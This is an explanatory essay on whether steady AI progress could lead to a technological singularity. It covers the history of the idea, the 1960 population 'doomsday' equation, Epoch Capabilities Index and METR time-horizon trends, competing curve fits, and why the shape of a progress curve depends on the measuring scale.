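# Would steady linear AI progress lead to a technological singularity, and what could change its course?

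## What do "steady linear progress" and "technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change so fast or so far that human life no longer resembles its past. The idea took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, and for decades it appeared mostly in science fiction and a few academic essays. Companies now mention it in announcements. In July 2026 Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way, though he also described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

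Many people who argue about whether AI is heading toward a singularity are arguing about different things. "Singularity" has at least three meanings, and "steady progress" means little unless we specify what is increasing and on which scale.

### Training and testing a model

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are very large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. Further training then rewards helpful answers, or solutions that a program can check, such as code that runs correctly. All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation used to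 train or run a model, which researchers usually count in operations (single additions or multiplications).

To find out what the finished model can do, testers give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them: several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, say. Plot the best score available each year and you have a curve. Steady linear progress means that this curve is a straight line, because the best model's score rises by the same amount every year. (Whether real scores have behaved like that is a separate matter, and so is whether a point gained near the top of a scale is worth as much as one near the bottom.)

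### Four shapes of growth

Suppose a capability score rises from 100 to 110 in a year. Linear growth adds another 10 points every year, while exponential growth adds another 10 percent. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising; in the example below, it is 10 percent in the first year, 11 in the second, 12 in the third and so on. The hyperbolic example follows the formula 1,100/(11 − t), where t is the number of years since the start.

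| Growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 110 | 150 | 200 | 210 | 300 |
| Exponential | 100 | 110 | 161 | 259 | 285 | 673 |
| Super-exponential | 100 | 110 | 176 | 386 | 463 | 3,445 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 110 | 183 | 1,100 | infinite | no value |

The hyperbola differs from the other curves because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The exponential score doubles about every 7.3 years, forever, while the hyperbolic score takes 5.5 years to double, then 2.75, then a little under 1.4. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into 11 years, so the score passes every finite number before year 11, which is what makes it a mathematical singularity.

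Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential because its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but not all super-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a family of curves that outgrow every exponential and still have a finite value at every date. The third row of the table shows one of them.

The rows are identical after one year, and modest measurement noise could hide their differences for several more. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that a short piece of an exponential looks straight, so people extend the recent pace into the future and greatly underestimate progress. Kurzweil called this habit the "intuitive linear" view and estimated that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. The warning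 about short stretches of curve is sound, but the 20,000-year figure is hard to take literally, because it relies on Kurzweil's own estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade and because there is no agreed unit for "progress" in general.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The narrowest meaning of "singularity" is mathematical and describes an equation in which the modelled quantity exceeds every finite value by a definite date. Writers on AI also use the word for an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems improve their successors and progress speeds up rapidly as a result. They also use it for the arrival of machines so capable that people can no longer predict what will happen. Historically, writers have conflated these three meanings.

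The use of "singularity" for technological change starts with an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam, a mathematician, recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam says little more about it than this one sentence, which doesn't mention intelligent machines. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term, which both men knew, for a point near which a function swings so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value, instead of heading off to infinity. Nothing in the sentence shows that either man meant it technically, but if they did, it suggests unpredictability more than infinite speed.

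The idea of an intelligence explosion came from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first one in the twentieth century.

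Good's argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than its designer, or how long each design takes. If every successor took a year and improved on its predecessor by the same 10 points, Good's chain of self-designing machines would improve linearly, as in the linear row of the table, and would not be an explosion. Good did see that the chain might go beyond human understanding. In the paper's abstract, he predicts that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, and adds "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

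Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that ignorance central to the singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, describes a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can by letting animals live or die. Minds that did this much faster still would be to us roughly what we are to other animals, which do not forecast human affairs. Vinge noted that science-fiction writers had already met this problem, because their careful extrapolations kept leading to a future they could not know.

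Vinge noted one difference from von Neumann, who seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". (Elsewhere in the same paper he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence, so even Vinge did not keep the meanings separate.) He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which has not yet passed. He also wrote that if the singularity is not coming, one symptom would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s, because designers could not automate the growing complexity of their work.

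Kurzweil did the most to popularise the word "singularity", and is also the writer people most often misread as predicting infinite growth. Kurzweil's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth would look vertical to people living through it, but the rates "will still be finite". When Kevin Kelly criticised the book's reasoning about exponential curves, Kurzweil replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that he was comparing the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot easily see, and where densities are large but not infinite. Kurzweil also thought that people could reason some distance past the horizon, which Vinge doubted.

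Few people forecast a literal mathematical singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality some time before the date when it predicts infinity. The other two meanings of singularity don't require anything to become infinite. AI progress could accelerate sharply for three years and then level off, which would still be an intelligence explosion. Or machines could improve slowly until nobody can anticipate what they will do, without an intelligence explosion.

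### A hyperbola that reached its date

The best-known forecast of a mathematical singularity was about human population. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois predicted that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world had about 8.3 billion people in July 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections.

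Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual equation, in which the number of people added each year is the population times a growth rate. If the rate stays constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists commonly let the rate fall as the population rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the result is an S-shaped curve that flattens out. *Doomsday* proposed that the human growth rate might instead rise with population. People communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might support better technology and improve living conditions. Growth would then be hyperbolic instead of exponential.

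They then fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N ≈ 179 billion / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left until the critical date. The fit put that date at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal works out at 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday; the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke.

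The curve fit nearly two thousand years of population data with a typical error of about 7 percent. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) shows that real population stayed close to the curve until the 1990s, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Population has since fallen far below the curve. For the middle of 2025, the formula gives about 131 billion people, while the UN figure is 8.23 billion. Even if the critical date is moved later by the full 5.5 years of its error range, with the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 27 billion.

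The formula's failure shows up much earlier in the population growth rate than in the totals. Under the formula, growth should have climbed from about 1.6 percent a year in 1963 to 2.7 percent in 1990 and roughly 15 percent in 2020. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that actual growth peaked at just over 2 percent in 1963 and had fallen below 1 percent by 2020. So the assumption behind the hyperbola failed in the 1960s. The totals seemed to fit the formula for another thirty years only because actual growth had been faster than the formula predicted, and the curve took that long to catch up.

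The break came because people had smaller families, not because of famine or a shortage of land. Larger populations and better technology still led to more food and longer lives, but no longer to faster population growth. The average number of births per woman fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in the UN's 2024 estimates, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, and the UN expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Von Foerster and colleagues had partly expected this. Their paper ends by recommending a control on births that would hold families to "just a little above two children", and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that they never believed in the doomsday.

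Hyperbolic growth has since returned as a hypothesis about software, as Li, Gao and colleagues noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a month before the predicted date. In this version, AI systems take the place of the extra people. They enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. The population loop broke because human reproduction changed, and software has no close equivalent to reproduction, so the missed date is weak evidence against the AI version. The thirty-year delay is more worrying for anyone who wants to test such a theory, because a feedback loop can break or start well before the totals show it.

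### Infinity and finite thresholds

Linear growth cannot produce a mathematical singularity in the quantity being measured, because a score that gains 10 points a year is finite in every year. The score will still eventually pass any finite level. Starting from 100, it reaches 1,000 in year 90 and a million in year 99,990, whereas growth of 10 percent a year would reach a million in 97 years.

If superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, has a place on the scale, it would be at a finite level. The same is true of the level of capability at which humans could no longer predict what happens next. Steady linear progress could therefore lead to the kind of singularity that Vinge described. It could take ten years or ten thousand, depending on how fast capability increases and how high the threshold is.

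## Has AI progress followed a straight line?

On one widely used scale, AI progress since 2023 looks like two straight lines, the second more than twice as steep as the first. The research organisation Epoch AI produces this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by combining each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while models of the older kind gained about 6 points a year. The newest models, released in November 2026, score above the second line, so progress may be speeding up again.

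The steeper line begins with reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

### Two lines and a break

In September 2026, Epoch drew the newer line through 13 reasoning models, each of which set a record when it came out. Nine of them appear below, each with the score the line gives for its release date.

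| Model | Released | ECI score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
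| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

All 13 models are within about 2.2 points of the line, or roughly eight weeks of progress at that pace. Some of this close fit comes from the method, since records can only go up and Epoch chose the line to fit these models. The difference from the older line is harder to attribute to the method. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5, the last big model without reasoning training, scored 137.6 almost two years later. If the best models had stayed on that older line, the record in June 2026 would have been about 144 instead of 162.

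The date of the break is less certain than its size. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed it in April 2024, five months before o1, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. That analysis used scores from as early as December 2021, and Epoch warned that those from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the increase in pace at 90 percent, so both of Epoch's methods find that the pace roughly doubled sometime in 2024.

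### Is the line still holding?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 174, against a previous record of 169. Epoch's September line, extended to that day, gives about 168, so Fable 5.2 is about six points above it. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have reached 174 only around April 2027. Epoch also published a range that should contain the next record-setting score nine times out of ten, and 174 is about the top of that range for early November.

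Progress seemed to slow between early June and the end of August, when no model in Epoch's data beat Claude Fable 5. By the end of August, the best score was about 2.5 points below the trend line. GPT-6 Astra brought the record back to the line in September. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives it 166 overall, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software.

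Part of the six-point gap could come from changes in the scoring. Epoch adopted a new statistical method in November, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Some individual scores have moved further. Astra had 166 points when Lee first described its results and 169 by November. Fable 5.1 went from 164 to 166 even before the new method, according to the October standings in Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Comparing a November score with a line drawn from September's data could easily be off by two or three points.

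Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but point out that it is one data point. There are now arguably two, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index later that month, and a second company's model makes a fluke less likely. (Neither model is close to doing everything a person does at work: Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.)

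A similar question arose in the spring, after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd asked whether the trend had started to bend upward. Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on the ECI, close to the line, although Anthropic's own version of the index showed a much larger jump. Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 Pro was only 1.6 points above the line and Fable 5 only half a point, and no model set a record over the summer. The November scores are a much bigger departure from the trend than anything in that episode, but the same test applies to them. If the best score is still around 174 next April, Fable 5.2 was just early. A score of about 180 by then would mean a one-off jump followed by the old pace, and anything much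 higher would mean a steeper trend.

The line could also steepen for a less dramatic reason: a different company takes the lead. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of short notes started in 2024), argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's. Ten of the 13 models on Epoch's newer line are OpenAI's, so for most of that time the frontier trend was nearly the same as OpenAI's. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it also sped up by a factor of about two, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

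Epoch's scores fit this fairly well. Anthropic's best model gained about 13.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and about 25 points a year from then to Fable 5.2. These rates are rough because they depend on the choice of first and last model. If nostalgebraist is right that each company has sped up only once, and that Anthropic's speed-up came later from the same kind of reasoning training, then the frontier has switched from one company's straight line to another's. That would be a much weaker sign of a coming explosion than one company speeding up twice.

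### Eight curves, tested on later data

A curve can fit the data better even when a straight line fits well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight candidate formulas, from a single line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated.

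| Candidate | Formula | How progress behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or one with a bend | Software picks the date of any bend |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Gains grow very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Each year's gain grows by a fixed amount |
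| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Gains grow, at a speed that p sets |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Each year's gain grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at the date t₀ |

Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to, because more flexible curves nearly always fit past data more closely. The researchers first fitted each curve only to early models, ending in June 2024 for the ECI, and measured its error on later ones. They then added one more model to the early group, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. They also prepared the data in four ways (using only record-setting models, for example, or only the main numbered releases of three companies) and checked whether removing a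 few observations would change which curve ranked first.

Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (how long a task a model can complete), and an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks. Overall, the reasoning split did better on these three than the other candidates, including the hyperbola, the only one with a mathematical singularity. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

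The margin was too small to settle the matter, though. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The researchers also chose the reasoning split already knowing that reasoning models had arrived and mattered. Someone forecasting in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line, and the two-line result cannot be used to predict when a third might start. Epoch adds that "reasoning" is an imperfect label for what changed, because in the same few months developers also let models use more compute while answering and gave them much more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

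The fourth measure, an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models taking this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real break in the trend.

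This exception matters because the three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both fields, so both are easy targets for reinforcement learning, and AI companies have worked hard on them. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on skills that can't be checked this way. The study therefore gives good evidence that progress sped up on the skills companies could most easily train, but weaker evidence about other skills.

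### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, measures progress in hours of human work. Its researchers record how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. Models tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon.

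The first version of the study came out in March 2025. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR used 170 tasks, ranging from small software jobs to research problems that take an expert about eight hours, and found that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. This growth is exponential in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, so Epoch used the logarithm of the horizon in its comparison.

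According to the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, METR's researchers noticed in 2025 that models released from 2024 onwards followed a faster trend, but they had few recent models to go on. In 2026 METR revised the measure, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones, and the faster trend became clearer. The horizons of models from 2024 and 2025 had doubled about every four months, or grown eightfold a year. Epoch estimated a smaller speed-up, of 40 percent from October 2024. The time horizon trend therefore changed in the same year as the ECI trend, though the two measures are not fully independent, since both depend heavily on programming.

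The best models have since become too good for METR's tasks to measure reliably. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 14 hours, and the longest task in the set takes 30 hours. Estimates become unreliable some way below 30 hours, because finding the length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that it usually fails. Todd guessed from other benchmarks that Mythos would have a horizon of about 40 hours, which METR's tasks cannot confirm.

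Horizons at a higher success rate are much shorter and stay measurable for longer. Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about one hour with 80 percent success. By that measure it was on METR's trend or slightly below, while its 14-hour horizon was slightly above it. Todd therefore treated the 80 percent horizon as the main one to track.

### The case for an S-curve

Exponential growth in the real world often turns out to be the first half of an S-curve, which steepens, passes an inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling. Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit this shape too. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so by this estimate the fastest growth was already over.

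The result depends heavily on how one measures errors. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold error counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizons themselves, so the early models, with horizons of seconds or minutes, hardly matter, and the shape of the curve depends on the last few models. The S-curve's average squared error was about 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR's fit did not minimise that measure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

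Newer models have ruled out the single S-curve. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in June 2025 would limit the horizon to twice its level at that time. METR's estimates for the best models of mid-2025 were around two hours, which would put the ceiling at about four. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same week as the paper, has a horizon of 14 hours.

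Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which an AI system's capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve. Suppose there are three, all growing at the same percentage rate at first. Capability then grows at three times that rate. It slows to twice that rate when the first technology levels off, slows again when the second does, and stops growing after the third. Over a long period, this can look like a single exponential, although the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The percentage growth rate of METR's horizons, however, rose in 2024. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can allow for that rise because it has just two technologies, and the second, reasoning, contributes only in models trained for it.

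In that fit, the basic abilities of language models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning occurs.

The forecast looked fairly accurate for about three months. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, three days after the predicted inflection point, and nothing beat its ECI score all summer. But the record still rose by more than 11 points between June and November, almost twice the pace of Epoch's line. This is strong evidence against a plateau in 2026, but it is indirect, because the forecast was about hours of work, which the ECI does not measure. METR's tasks are too short to test the forecast directly. A new training method may also have arrived in the meantime that counts as the breakthrough Ge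 and colleagues allowed for. In that case, their dates would be wrong, but their account of how progress works could still be right.

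## Does the shape of the curve depend on the scale?

Since 2024 the best ECI score has risen in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizons have doubled every few months. Progress looks steady on one chart and explosive on the other, even though they cover many of the same models. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or about every four months, which matches the pace METR found.

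So "AI progress is linear" is partly a claim about AI and partly a claim about the measuring scale.

### Thermometers and exams

Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. Celsius is therefore an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the two temperatures are 283 and 293, a difference of 3.5 percent. Kelvin is a ratio scale, so percentages and doublings make sense on it.

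We can usually learn less from exam scores. Suppose an exam has ten questions at each of ten levels of difficulty, and three students can answer everything up to levels 4, 6 and 7. They score 40, 60 and 70. The teacher then replaces the questions at levels 8 to 10 with thirty more at level 7, and the same students score 40, 60 and 100. Their order is the same, but the gap between the top two has grown from 10 points to 40, even though no student has improved. A scale on which we can trust only the order is called an ordinal scale.

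*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes these scales in the standard way, by how much we can change the numbers without losing their meaning. We can multiply an interval scale by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. We can stretch an ordinal scale in any way that keeps the order, so it can't support any claim about the curve's shape. The right stretching turns any curve that keeps rising into a straight line or an exponential. A claim of linear growth needs at least an interval scale, and a claim of 10 percent growth a year needs a ratio scale.

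The ECI is at best an interval scale, because its zero and unit are conventions. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-5 19 percent above GPT-4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) anchored the original version to an older benchmark, and there GPT-5 is 66 percent above GPT-4, at 2.65 against 1.60. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a similar scale with GPT-4o at zero, so growth from GPT-4o can't be expressed as a percentage. An exponential fitted to the ECI therefore needs an adjustable baseline, like the constant a in the formula that Epoch tested.

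### Chess ratings

Chess shows how one record of progress can have several shapes. Players have Elo ratings, and if we ignore draws, the chance that a player rated A beats a player rated B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, which equals 10^((A − B)/400). A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year and always plays an opponent who never improves.

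| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises linearly. The odds grow by 78 percent every year, which is exponential, and the chance of winning flattens out as if the program had stopped improving. Ord points out that Elo is just the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which a player with twice the strength has twice the odds against any given opponent. Real chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and Ord finds it unclear whether their progress is "best described as exponential or linear". (A mathematical singularity is less sensitive to this choice, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.)

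### How the ECI gets its spacing

The ECI works much like Elo, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results, which now cover 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

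Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Rearranging the formula shows the resemblance to chess:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, those odds should grow about threefold a year on WeirdML and 19-fold on ARC-AGI. Linear growth in the ECI therefore means exponential growth in the odds, as it does with Elo.

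The link function relates capability to scores and determines the spacing of the scale. Take three models that score 50, 80 and 95 percent on ARC-AGI. With a logistic link function, the second model is 6.6 ECI points above the first, and the third is 7.4 points above the second. If scores instead rise in proportion to capability until they reach 100 percent, the first gap is twice as large as the second. If the models came out at one-year intervals, progress sped up slightly according to the logistic function, but its pace halved if scores are proportional to capability.

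Ho and colleagues tried both link functions on their data, and the two predicted unseen scores about equally well. They chose the logistic because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability in the middle of a benchmark and level off smoothly at either end. The choice probably matters less for the long trend than for my three invented scores, because a typical model has middling scores on some benchmarks, and both curves are nearly straight in that range.

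A stronger assumption is that the same link function suits every benchmark, once its difficulty and slope are set. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve instead, we could replace every C with e^C, bend the curves to compensate, and predict exactly the same scores. We could then use the ECI to rank models, but not to measure how much better one is than another. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, draws a related distinction between average accuracy, which testers observe, and estimated ability, which is defined by a particular statistical model.

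### Why steady scores give exponential time horizons

METR's formula has the same form. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give a model's chance of completing a task as

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time that skilled people take, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The logarithm of the horizon plays the part of capability, and the logarithm of human time plays the part of difficulty. But METR got its difficulties by timing people, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours altogether, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from the scores of the AI models themselves.

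Suppose a test has ten tasks of 1 minute, ten of 2 minutes, ten of 4 minutes and so on up to 512 minutes (about eight and a half hours), and each year the best model masters the next length. The top raw score would rise by 10 percentage points a year, and the time horizon would double every year. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which is about 17 doublings. If each doubling contained the same number of tasks, mastering one more would add about 6 percentage points to the raw score.

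The raw score is linear here only because I picked task lengths that double. If the test had ten tasks at each whole-hour length from 1 to 10 hours, a model whose horizon started at 1 hour and doubled every year would score 10, 20, 40 and then 80 percent. The horizon is the better measure in this respect, because it depends less on how the test's designers spaced the tasks. The regular doubling of horizons is a finding about the models, since METR's formula doesn't force it.

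An hour of human work may not be a good unit of capability. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds and o3's at 110 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours, by an estimate slightly lower than Todd's. Measured in hours, the ten months between o3 and Opus 4.6 brought about five and a half times as much progress as all the years before. But the horizon doubled only about three times in those months, compared with nearly 12 times from GPT-2 to o3. The comparison is rough because METR revised its tasks in between. I don't think many people who have used these models would say that hours describe their progress better than doublings.

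The time people take on a task isn't proportional to their ability either. When METR had people fix problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The staff knew the code, but few would call them 5 to 18 times as capable. If the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, then the logarithm of the time horizon is closer to what we ordinarily mean by ability, and METR's exponential trend is a straight line on that scale.

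Timing a different group of people would multiply the horizons by some factor, but it would not change the doubling time as long as that factor was similar for short and long tasks. Requiring a higher success rate has much the same effect. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent, but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days instead of 207.

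### The case that there is no good scale

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord complained that forecasters had long lacked a good vertical axis for AI progress. He welcomed the time horizon because it measures very different tasks on a common scale, but noted that AI still failed at some tasks people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly did others that would take people an extremely long time. A sceptical essay from 2026 argues that AI capability has "no good y-axis" at all.

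The essay separates the step from a benchmark score to the skill that the benchmark tests and the step from that skill to capability in general. Both steps can be fairly loose if we only want to know which of two models is better, but they have to be nearly exact if we want to know how much better it is. Football scouts can time a player's sprint to a hundredth of a second, but the greatest footballers don't run ten times as fast as ordinary professionals, and no formula converts sprint times into footballing ability. On this view, even a perfect interval scale for answering benchmark questions would not be an interval scale for capability.

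The essay offers another explanation for the speed-up in 2024. Reasoning models appeared that year, but so did many new benchmarks, most of them for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. If these benchmarks test what the new models do best, then "general capability" on the ECI has shifted towards reasoning, which raises the scores of models that reason well. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as the older ones, as one would expect if this had happened.

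METR's task set may have a similar seam between its shortest tasks, which are single steps that take people under a minute, and the rest, which are whole pieces of work. On a job with 20 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 95 to 98 percent raises the chance of finishing from 36 to 67 percent. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden acceleration once the tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between the two groups of tasks, and according to the essay, progress on the raw score sped up at about the same place. If that is right, the ECI and the time horizon could agree about 2024 because they share a flaw.

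### Epoch's reasons for using the index

Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should, in theory, be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but that other things we care about need not change linearly with ECI points. The absolute slope of the trend has no meaning, and only changes in the slope show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

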